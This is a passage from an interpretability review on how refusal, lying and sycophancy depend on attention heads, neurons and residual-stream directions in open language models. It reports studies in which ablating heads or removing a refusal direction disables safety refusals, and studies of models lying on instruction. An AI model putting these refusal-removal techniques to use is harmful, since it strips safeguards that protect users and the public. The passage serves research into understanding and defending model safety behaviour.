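In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced how recognising sensitive content leads to a refusal. A model can recognise such content without refusing. In earlier work on four models, Frank could tell from the middle layers of each whether a question was politically sensitive, with at least 93.8 percent accuracy. Yet one model answered 94 percent of such questions with propaganda, and another answered 88 percent accurately. Frank therefore looked for the attention heads that connect recognition to the response, using pairs of prompts, one sensitive and the other a closely matched control.

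The analysis combines four methods:

1. Output attribution measures how much each head's contribution to the residual stream directly favours refusal words over the start of a normal answer.
2. Directional intervention weakens the part of a head's output that signals sensitive content, and measures how much more likely the normal answer becomes. Frank subtracts this part five times over, which reverses it, so the effects can be larger than those of an ordinary ablation.
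3. Activation interchange is activation patching between the two prompts in a pair, one head at a time and in both directions.
4. Knockout sets a head to zero and repeats the output attribution for later heads.

For the third method, let $\ell(s)$ and $\ell(c)$ measure how unlikely the model finds the normal answer after the sensitive prompt $s$ and the control prompt $c$. The gap $\ell(s) - \ell(c)$ is the model's reluctance to answer. The necessity and sufficiency of head $h$ are

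$$N_h = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad S_h = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c),$$

where $h \leftarrow c$ means that the head has its activations from the control prompt. A head with high necessity makes the model less reluctant when its activations come from the control. A head with high sufficiency makes the model reluctant to answer even a harmless prompt.

In Qwen3-8B, the methods ranked the heads very differently. Of the ten heads Frank tested by interchange, one in layer 17 had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency, but it ranked only 292nd of 1,152 in output attribution. This head, which Frank calls a gate, attends to the sensitive words in a prompt and to punctuation in the matched control. Heads in layers 22 and 23, which Frank calls amplifiers, attend mostly to formatting and position, and strengthen the push towards refusal. A search for heads that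 directly favour refusal words would find later heads and miss the gate.

Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B have a similar arrangement, but in different locations. The table gives necessity and sufficiency as percentages of the gap, averaged over 120 pairs.

| Model | Heads in total | Gate's layer | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by zeroing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 tested |
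| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 tested |

These effects are real but small. For Qwen, none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data matched the gate's combined score. In a smaller check, zeroing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent when zeroing random heads at similar depths. But swapping the gate's activations removes only about 1 percent of Qwen's reluctance. Feed-forward blocks account for roughly 23 percent of the direct contribution to refusal on varied prompts, and about 61 percent on prompts about a single topic.

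In each model, zeroing the gate also made one later head contribute more to refusal. In Phi, this was the head Frank identifies as the strongest amplifier. This may be a form of self-repair, and it complicates the view that amplifiers simply pass on the gate's signal.

A further limitation of the Qwen results is that Qwen3-8B outright refused only nine of 120 political prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen. Most of its tendency to avoid the normal answer must therefore have led to something other than refusal, such as evasion or a slanted account. Evidence about refusal itself has to come from the responses that the models wrote.

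### From internal effects to actual refusals

A first test used automated scoring and 30 harmful or sensitive prompts per condition. Phi still refused all 30 prompts with its gate removed. Intervening on 26 heads across several layers reduced its refusals to 18. In Gemma, intervening on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only to 29.

Frank then generated 720 responses from Phi, to 120 prompts under six conditions, and had people label 198 of them, 33 per condition. The two main raters did not know which condition a response came from, and they agreed on 194.

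| Heads intervened on in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 30, automated | Refusals out of 33, human-scored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 33 |
| The gate | 30 | 32 |
| A group of five in the gate's layer | 28 | 30 |
| A group of seven in layer 16 | not tested | 30 |
| Ten across several layers | not tested | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 | 18 | 14 |

According to the human labels, neither the gate nor either of the two single-layer groups is a cut set. However, each condition had only 33 responses, so the data are still consistent with a drop of up to 15 percentage points in the refusal rate when the gate is removed. The ten heads spread across layers are a cut set if refusal counts as surviving when the model refuses at least half the requests. For 15 prompts, raters labelled responses both with and without these heads removed. Removing the heads changed 11 of the responses from refusal to something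 else and none in the opposite direction.

That result still lacks a comparison with ten random heads from the same layers. It also lacks a coherence score, so a garbled response counts as a non-refusal.

Removing the larger group of 26 heads ended fewer refusals than removing the group of ten. Frank found that some heads suppress refusal, opposing the group led by the gate, so the larger group may include heads of both kinds. If that is the explanation, removing more of Phi's heads does not always weaken refusal further.

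Refusal in Phi probably doesn't depend on all ten heads being intact. The gate and the layer-16 group include the heads that Frank considers most important, so they probably overlap with the ten, yet removing them changed little. It seems more likely that refusal ends only when several of the ten are removed together. If it took at least five, random masks that ablate 4 percent of heads would end refusal only about twice in 100,000 tries.

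Frank's experiments also give some evidence about sufficiency. Frank gave Phi 120 harmful requests in an encoded form that it did not recognise, and it refused none of them. When Frank inserted the gate's activations from the plain versions of the same requests, Phi refused 58, according to an automated count. So in Phi the gate can help to start a refusal, although refusal of ordinary requests hardly changes without it. An "A or B" rule would produce the same two results. However, the rest of the model was running, so the gate is not a path set. In Qwen, neither the gate nor groups of up to ten heads restored any refusals, but Qwen refused only nine of those requests in plain text.

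Internal measurements predicted poorly which responses would change. Across 96 of the human-scored responses from altered models, the change in a measure of the sensitive-content signal correlated with refusal at 0.43. Once Frank removed the average differences between conditions, the correlation was −0.09, with a wide margin of error. A head's effect on an internal signal is therefore weak evidence that the head is part of a cut set for refusal.

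### Different components, same effect

If refusal depended on one small set of components, different methods of searching for important components should keep finding members of that set. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on the same models. Each component in the search was one row of a weight matrix, and each row computes one number in an attention or feed-forward block. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows.

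Eswar and colleagues reversed the earlier experiments by looking for rows whose removal makes a model refuse more. For each prompt, they took the average score of words that typically open a refusal and subtracted the average score of words that open a compliant answer. They used two attribution methods to estimate how much each row contributed to that difference. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the result back through the network layer by layer, while integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The team picked rows that favoured compliance more strongly on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, and penalised rows that mattered for language in general.

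On Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the selected rows raised refusal of hateful and criminal requests to between 82 and 95 percent, while the model refused at most 8 percent of matched harmless requests. The intact model refused 49 percent of the hateful requests. As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows, matching the number of LRP-selected rows in each layer. The table gives refusal rates for the LRP rows and the average over three random sets.

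| Type of request | Share of rows zeroed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The results for hate and crime are the cleanest, though the edited models lost 22 to 34 percentage points on school mathematics. They also refused far more often on a test of harmless requests designed to look harmful. For medical and legal requests, zeroing 10 percent of the rows damaged the models so broadly that their mathematics scores fell to zero.

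These sets are cut sets for compliance, not cut sets or path sets for refusal. Switching components off can therefore increase refusal, and Wei and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect when they removed the weights with the lowest refusal scores. So refusal is not a monotone function of weights or rows, though it could still be a monotone function of heads.

The two methods mostly chose different rows. For every model and type of request, only 3 to 6 percent of the rows that were in at least one method's top 1 percent were in both. Random selection would give an overlap of about 0.5 percent. Yet both methods found sets whose removal produced refusal, and neither method was better on every model. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets can produce the same effect.

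Finding many cut sets with no rows in common would show that compliance depends on many rows. If compliance depends on only $k$ rows, every cut set must contain at least one of them, because removing irrelevant rows does nothing. Cut sets that share no rows must each contain a different one of the $k$, so there can be at most $k$ such sets. Finding 11 of them would therefore rule out a 10-junta, and finding 101 would rule out a 100-junta. The same argument applies to refusal and its own cut sets.

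This comparison covers only two sets of rows, and they partly overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, each top-1-percent set has about 13,800 rows, and the two share between 800 and 1,600. If compliance depended on only a dozen of the shared rows, removing either set would end it, and the other rows in each set would not matter. The low overlap is therefore evidence against the claim that either method's full list is the mechanism, but compliance could still depend on a few rows.

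The settings that Eswar and colleagues selected for hate and crime make a shared core of a dozen rows less likely. The team tried removing as little as 0.5 percent of the rows, but got the most refusal, within its limits on side effects, by removing 1 or 2 percent. If removing a dozen rows accounted for all the refusal, removing thousands more should have added nothing. A direct test would be to zero only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones. If zeroing the unshared rows were enough to produce refusal, that would be much stronger evidence that no small core exists. In a similar comparison for general language ability, removing rows that LRP alone ranked as important did more damage than removing rows chosen by combining both rankings.

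Eswar and colleagues also cite a report that intervening on a single neuron can stop a model from refusing. Even a cut set of one neuron would not prove that refusal depends only on that neuron, as the "all four" rule showed.

The random controls are the closest thing here to a random-mask experiment on refusal. Zeroing a random 2 percent of rows, drawn from the same mix of layers as LRP's selection, lowered refusal of hateful requests from 49 to 27 percent on average. Random removal damages the model's other abilities too, so this drop may not mean that refusal depends on a great many rows. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing a random 5 percent of rows raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 13 to over 400. Zeroing rows chosen only for their high average activation lowered refusal of hateful requests further, to 12 percent.

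The rows also differed by type of request. In Qwen3-8B, the LRP sets for hate and crime overlapped by 45 percent and those for medical and legal requests by 29 percent, but neither the hate set nor the crime set overlapped with the medical or legal set by more than 13 percent. This is another reason to estimate influences separately for each type of request.

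## Is refusal carried by one direction or by many?

The best-known evidence that refusal depends on very little comes from removing a single direction from the residual stream. Hundreds of components can write along one direction, and removing it deletes all their contributions along it at once.

### A difference of averages

To compute a refusal direction, researchers take the residual stream's average over harmful requests, at one layer and token position, and subtract its average over harmless ones:

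$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t).$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x(t)$ is the stream vector for request $t$. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual requests. Researchers usually take the vectors from the formatting tokens between the request and the model's reply, because by then the model has processed the whole request.

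Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate direction. They tested the candidates on a separate set of requests and kept the one that was best at both ending refusal when removed and causing refusal when added.

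They then tested the models on 100 new harmful requests. The intact models refused nearly all of them, but removing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusal. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed most scores for general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but in the largest model of each family it lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by 1 to 3.5 points.

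For most of these models, then, removing this one direction is enough to disable refusal. But the effect can depend heavily on the prompt. With the direction removed, Llama-2-70B complied with 63 percent of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but with only 4 percent under its default one. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and add that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

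Later work supports the claim that such directions affect refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) extends the finding beyond English. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), researchers tested eight models by adding or subtracting varying amounts of each model's own refusal direction. Larger amounts changed refusal more, while random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. But when the researchers inserted text that made the models refuse more often, subtracting the direction undid 41 to 92 percent of the increase, so in some models the direction is only part of the cause.

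### One switch or a hundred

Arditi and colleagues show that removing a direction everywhere in a model is mathematically equivalent to stopping every attention head, feed-forward block and token embedding from writing along it. Removing a single direction therefore acts on the whole model.

Suppose 100 heads, ten in each of ten layers, write to a refusal direction. On a harmful request, each head adds one unit, nothing else contributes, and the model refuses if the total is above 50. The table shows how refusal depends on the switches, with influences calculated when each switch is set on or off by its own fair coin flip.

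| What each switch turns off | Number of switches | The model refuses if | Influence of each switch | Smallest cut set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction | 1 | the direction is intact | 1 | the direction |
| A layer of heads | 10 | at least six layers are intact | 0.25 | any five layers |
| A head | 100 | at least 51 heads are intact | 0.08 | any 50 heads |

If the switch is the direction, refusal is a dictator function, meaning that one input decides the output. If the switches are attention heads, refusal in the same model is close to a majority function, where the output follows most of the inputs. Ablating a random 4 percent of the heads would almost never end refusal, while removing the direction would end it every time.

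Removing the direction shows the outcome for only two of the $2^{100}$ head masks, those with every head on or every head off. The direction would still be a dictator if the threshold were 99 units or zero instead of 50. But at 99, removing any one head would end refusal, while at zero, one remaining head would be enough to preserve it.

The dictator result is also trivial in one sense. A Boolean function of one switch can only be a constant, a dictator or the negation of a dictator. If the direction is the only switch and removing it ends refusal, refusal must be a dictator. The claim that refusal depends on this direction alone is informative only when the experimenter can switch off other directions too.

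Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured a real case that resembles the example. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, lowered its refusal rate from 57.5 percent to zero. Reblitz-Richardson also scored how specifically each attention head writes along this direction just before the reply. The top head accounted for 11.7 percent of the total score, the top ten for 45 percent, and the top 67 for 80 percent. One of the top ten pushed against refusal. Feed-forward blocks did 38 percent of the writing along this direction.

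A rough calculation shows why the threshold matters. Suppose the heads do the other 62 percent of the writing, in proportion to their scores, and removing one head doesn't change what the others write. An experimenter who ablated only heads would need to remove about 70 of them if refusal ended once half of the total writing was gone, but only about nine if it ended once a quarter was gone.

An experimenter could estimate the threshold by gradually removing the direction and noting when refusal stops. They could use that estimate to predict how many heads must be ablated to stop refusal, then ablate those heads to test whether their contributions simply add up.

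### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. Their search rewarded a direction for ending refusal when removed and causing it when added, and penalised it for changing answers to harmless requests. They then searched for whole sets of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

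$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors, except zero.

Researchers found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. More of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, though the decline was smaller in the larger Qwen models.

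If removing any one of five perpendicular directions ends refusal, and those directions are the switches, then refusal depends on all five. This follows from the earlier argument about cut sets with no members in common. But the model might still be using only one direction. Suppose that it refuses when the stream extends far enough along a unit vector $v$, and that a harmful request puts the stream at $a v$. Removing a direction $\hat r$ at an angle $\theta$ to $v$ leaves an extension of

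$$v \cdot \big(a v - a(\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r\big) = a\,(1 - \cos^2\theta).$$

For five perpendicular directions spaced evenly around $v$, $\cos^2\theta$ is $\tfrac15$, so removing one of them lowers the extension by a fifth. If the model needs more than 80 percent of the usual extension to refuse, removing any one of the five directions stops it from refusing. A cone is therefore weak evidence that the model has several refusal mechanisms.

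Perpendicular directions can also affect each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-averages direction, but removing either one made the other weaker further on. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the stream's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

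They found several directions that nearly met this criterion. Removing any one of these stopped far more refusals than removing a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the first made the model comply with roughly 36 percent of harmful requests. Compliance rose as they removed more directions, and removing four together stopped more refusals than removing the difference-of-averages direction.

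Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct mechanisms. However, perpendicular pieces of a single direction $v$ would also come close to passing the independence test, and removing more of them would also end more refusals. The search may have favoured similar directions because it used the same target answers each time. Finding two sets of components whose removal ends refusal of different kinds of request would be better evidence for separate mechanisms.

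Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for this in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a stream vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. At layer 20, they removed either the 250 features most specific to harmful requests or the 250 most specific to questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?"

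| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 250 for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| 250 for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features changed nothing, and the model never refused neutral questions. This is clearer evidence than a cone that refusal depends on separate groups of features, but each figure comes from only 10 to 20 prompts. The fall to 35 percent also partly reflects a change in wording. A judge model's labels, which separated outright refusals from evasions, showed that removing the second group of features mostly turned refusals into evasions, and the tested model disclosed little more than before.

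The two groups could still feed a shared mechanism later in the network. Khindkar and Povarova think separate circuits are more likely, because the groups took effect at different depths. But at layer 31, removing the features for harmful requests also weakened refusal of questions about the model, so the circuits may overlap at that depth. They also cite Joad and colleagues, who found a different direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Adding any one of these directions caused refusal about equally well, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal.

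### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests produced stream vectors similar to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, their vectors were closer to those of other accepted requests.

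Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so to tell the effects apart, they appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

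A reader of the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The reply conceded that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting words of refusal. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with mixed results. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed a third of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B, but in Llama-3.1-8B an initial effect disappeared once the test controlled for the size of the added vector and included random directions.

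There is further evidence that models can represent harm without refusing. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used a single direction to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in 12 models. These included base models, which have had no safety training, and models modified to remove refusal.

Harm and refusal can look like one direction or two, depending partly on where researchers measure them. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, took both directions from the last position before the reply and found them closely aligned. Zhao and colleagues found refusal at that same position, so the residual stream there may mostly reflect the decision whether to refuse.

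Rodríguez and colleagues compared refusal in chat with refusal when models have software tools to call. All eight models refused fewer harmful requests when they had tools. The refusal rate fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points, with the largest drop in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94 to 10 percent. Much of the drop appeared once the relevant tools were visible, even though the prompt still asked for an answer in prose.

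The models still represented the harm in tool requests. When one harmful and one benign tool request were chosen at random, the harmful one scored higher along the harm direction computed from chat 76 to 91 percent of the time. But at the same score, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues describe this as a higher threshold for refusal.

In the example with 100 heads, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 units would shrink the smallest cut set from 50 heads to ten, although every head would still write the same amount. Refusal should then be easier to disrupt. Rodríguez and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among requests that the models refused in both chat and tool use, removing a smaller share of a refusal direction was enough to end refusal in tool use than in chat.

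### When removing a direction does not end refusal

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson computed three refusal directions in the model and removed each one while it responded to new harmful requests. Removing the direction from the end of the prompt turned 4 percent of refusals into coherent compliance, and removing the direction from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole reasoning ended 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

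The model's reasoning may explain this. When Reblitz-Richardson started the reasoning with an argument that a request was harmful, the model refused all seven benign requests. The opposite argument made it comply with six of ten harmful requests that it normally refused. If the model's own reasoning can also change whether it refuses, a direction computed at the end of the prompt may miss much of what decides the outcome. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) also reports that, in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal.

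Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, but testing three directions is not enough to show this. An optimisation search, like the one that found the cones, might find a direction that works. The result does show that the standard method of finding a refusal direction can fail completely.

Removing a single direction also only partly removes refusal in other models. In the standard, non-reasoning Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the refusal rate from 90 to 47.5 percent. Accuracy on moral judgements also fell, from 75 to 60 percent, while removing random directions hardly changed accuracy. The model therefore seems to use the information in this direction for more than refusal.

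The effect of removing even a single direction can depend on the method. In OLMo-3, editing the weights to remove the direction ended refusal, but deleting it from the residual stream at one point, after layer 16, raised refusal from 62 to 78 percent. Of 100 requests, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way. All the outputs were coherent, so damage to the model's language does not explain the difference.

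### Is any choice of component privileged?

In the study of tool use, the conclusion depended on whether Rodríguez and colleagues tested neurons or attention heads. They selected neurons that contributed more to the harm direction in chat than in tool use, and others that contributed more in tool use. In all seven models where they ran this test, ablating a setting's own neurons weakened its harm signal more than ablating the other setting's neurons did. They did not find this pattern consistently when they repeated the experiment with attention heads, so only the neuron results suggest that chat and tool use are partly separate. The experiment measured the harm signal, so it doesn't show whether refusal itself would split in the same way.

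Influence, junta and cut set are defined only relative to a list of switches, and no theorem determines what should be on the list. The architecture gives some reason to prefer heads and neurons. Each head computes its own attention weights and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so they are separate parts of the computation whatever behaviour is being studied. There is no similar reason to prefer the axes of the residual stream, which are arbitrary.

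A single direction that matters is easier to find than a single head, because researchers choose directions by looking at the behaviour and have unlimited candidates. At the last layer, the architecture guarantees that such a direction exists. A model computes each token's score as the dot product of the stream (after a rescaling step) with a fixed vector for that token. Whether "Sorry" scores higher than "Sure" as the first word of a reply therefore depends on the stream's position along one direction, the difference between the two tokens' vectors. This holds for any pair of tokens, including pairs unrelated to refusal, such as "Rome" and "Paris".

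Arditi and colleagues' result goes well beyond this guarantee. They computed a direction from a few hundred requests, and removing it ended refusal of new requests on many topics with little effect on most other abilities. This is good evidence that many different harmful requests lead to refusal through a shared signal, but we can infer little from it about how many heads produce that signal.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose that one head writes along 100 perpendicular directions, and that later layers produce a refusal if more than half of those directions are intact. Refusal is then a dictator function of the heads but close to a majority function of the directions. So a direction is not always a coarser unit than a head, and a result about one can't replace a result about the other.

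A direction is the natural unit for explaining how a model decides to refuse when many components feed a signal that later layers use as a whole. Predicting what happens when particular heads fail requires switching individual heads on or off. A study should report results for both directions and heads, because in OLMo-3 removing one direction ended refusal, but dozens of heads and the feed-forward blocks wrote along that direction.

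## Do lying and deception depend on a few attention heads?

Most experiments on the components behind false statements have looked at attention heads. These experiments cover lies that the prompt asks for, agreement with a user's mistake, and deception that helps a model reach a goal. Researchers know most about lies that the prompt asks for and least about unprompted deception, which is the greatest safety concern.

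### Lies that the prompt asks for

In an early experiment, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023, *Localizing Lying in Llama*) asked Llama-2-70B-chat whether easy statements about science, companies and other topics were true or false. It judged 96 percent of the science statements correctly with an honest system prompt, and 4 percent with a prompt telling it always to give wrong answers. A model that didn't know the answers would get about half of them right, so to score as low as 4 percent, Llama has to work out the truth and then reverse it.

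They then copied activations from the honest run into the lying run, over the last 25 token positions. Copying all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 made the model answer correctly about 63 percent of the time. Next, they left one head at a time out of the patch and kept the 46 heads, 0.9 percent of the model's total, whose omission lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46 raised accuracy to 83 percent, perhaps because some of the other heads made correct answers less likely.

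The figure of 46 depends on the search method. Campbell and colleagues tested each head on 50 statements, so a head could be counted for changing a single answer. The search would also miss pairs of heads that compensate for each other.

They also copied the 46 heads in the opposite direction, from the lying run into the honest run. The table gives accuracy for two of the instructions to lie. They had chosen the heads using only the first instruction and only science statements.

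| Instruction to lie | Topic | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run, heads from honest run | Honest run, heads from lying run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer | Science | 96% | 4% | 83% | 20% |
| Always give the wrong answer | Companies | 98% | 3% | 72% | 9% |
| Always give the wrong answer | Inventions | 81% | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | Science | 96% | 8% | 89% | 71% |
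| Answer in a deceptive manner | Companies | 98% | 2% | 98% | 95% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | Inventions | 81% | 14% | 61% | 85% |

When the model was instructed to answer deceptively, patching honest activations into the 46 heads fully restored correct answers on statements about companies. Patching lying activations into the same heads produced hardly any lies. If these heads at these positions alone controlled whether the model lied, the second patch would have made it lie too. Lying under this instruction must therefore also depend on other components or on the same heads at earlier tokens.

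Campbell and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a head's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs. In later layers, some were wrong up to 90 percent of the time, as one would expect if the model first works out the truth and then reverses it. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it answers. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes a method for connecting the two kinds of evidence. The method copies average activations from lying runs into honest runs and measures whether the heads that change the answer also rotate the direction that separates true statements from false ones.

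Huan and colleagues looked for a cut set for lying in Llama-3.1-8B. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose twelve heads from 1,024, too many to test, so they used greedy ablation. At each step they added the head whose removal reduced lying the most, which takes 12,222 comparisons to find twelve heads. With all twelve off, the model gave wrong answers about as often when told to lie as when asked plainly, which was less than 10 percent of the time for these questions.

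This is better evidence for a cut set than most refusal experiments provide. The lying score counts gibberish as a lie, so it could fall that far only if the model went back to answering correctly.

However, the twelve heads may be involved in following the instruction to lie rather than in lying itself. Huan and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how the instruction affects the answer. The formatting tokens before the reply collect information about the question's subject around layer 10, and about words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last token around layer 13. Removing heads along this route might have the same effect as deleting the word "lie" from the prompt.

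They showed that the formatting tokens matter much less when the model tells the truth. But answering truthfully doesn't require the model to follow an unusual instruction. A better comparison would be an instruction that changes the answer without asking for a lie, such as naming the capital of a neighbouring country. If disabling the twelve heads also stopped the model from following that instruction, the heads would not be specific to lying.

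*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives another reason to run such controls. On a copying task, it found five heads whose removal had a larger effect on new data than removing random heads, but it could not reliably show that they were specific to the task. It also compared two ways of zeroing a head. Zeroing before the attention block mixes the heads' outputs removes a single head, but zeroing afterwards does not. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

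Several of the heads that Huan and colleagues found have large effects on their own. They zeroed the 64 heads in layers 13 and 15 one at a time, and lying fell sharply for a few heads but barely changed for most. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, but reported the twelve-head result only for Llama. Heads with effects this large should be easy to detect with random masks, so the kind of experiment proposed earlier for refusal would suit lying on request well.

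The only evidence that the result carries over to longer answers is one printed example. Huan and colleagues asked the model for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, and the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans. With twenty heads turned off instead of twelve, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon. In their experiments with a dishonest sales agent, they added an honesty direction to the residual stream in layers 10 to 15 and did not turn off any heads, so those results don't show how many heads lying depends on.

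### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, including agreeing when they are wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied it in twelve models with prompts like "I believe the answer is Sydney. Am I correct?" Pandey compared this with what the paper calls factual lying. For that task, Pandey asked the models whether statements were true or false, and compared their activations on true statements with those on false ones. The models were not asked to lie, despite the task's name.

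Pandey scored each head by how much its output changes between right and wrong claims:

$$w_h = \left\lVert W_h\,(\bar v_h^{\,\text{wrong}} - \bar v_h^{\,\text{right}}) \right\rVert.$$

Here $\bar v_h$ is the head's average output at the last token of the prompt, and $W_h$ is the matrix that converts it into a contribution to the residual stream. For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey listed the top $\sqrt N$ (rounded up) for each task. Two such lists would share about one head by chance. In the twelve models, the lists shared between 40 and 87 percent of their heads.

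For seven models, Pandey also compared the sycophancy list with one for lying on request. The table shows both comparisons for six of them.

| Model | Heads on each list | Shared by sycophancy and true/false judgement | Shared by sycophancy and lying on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
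| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |

The overlaps are far above chance, but the formula makes the lists short, so their length is not evidence that either behaviour depends on only a few heads. The score also measures how much a head's output changes, not whether that change affects the answer. When Pandey ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by activation patching instead, the top-15 lists for sycophancy and true/false judgement shared only three heads.

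Some of the overlap may also come from heads that are active in many tasks. Pandey tested this in Gemma-2-2B by replacing the true/false task with other tasks. When the new task still involved judging whether an answer was correct, 13 of 15 heads overlapped with the sycophancy list, compared with 5 when it did not.

In the most informative experiment, Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. Agreement with wrong claims rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy on the true/false questions went from 69 to 70 percent. Accuracy should have fallen if these heads stored the facts, or if the model could judge claims only through them, so the other components must supply enough knowledge to answer the questions. The rise in agreement means that the 13 heads normally help the model resist a user who is wrong. They seem to pass on a signal that the claim is false, which affects whether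 the model agrees.

So the 13 heads are a cut set for correcting the user, if that behaviour counts as surviving when the model corrects at least half of the mistakes. They are not a cut set for sycophancy. Removing these heads makes a model less truthful, whereas removing the twelve heads in Huan and colleagues' study made a model more truthful. A claim that "honesty depends on a few heads" should therefore specify whether removing the heads makes the model more or less truthful.

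Removing the heads could just make the model more likely to say yes. This is plausible in Gemma, where the direction that the shared heads write along raises the scores of words such as "none" at one end and "yes" at the other. Measuring how often the altered model agrees with users who are right would show whether it can still distinguish them from users who are wrong. A more demanding true/false test would also help, because a score of 69 percent is only 19 points above guessing, assuming that half the statements are true.

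Not all models behave like Gemma. Pandey zeroed the shared heads in six models and compared the effect with zeroing random heads whose output matrices had the same norms. In five models, zeroing the shared heads increased agreement more than the control did, though only slightly more in Mistral-7B. The sixth, Qwen3-8B, agreed with every wrong claim when intact, and zeroing the shared heads lowered its agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on true/false questions was 50 percent before and after, which is no better than guessing, so this test cannot show that the model's knowledge survived.

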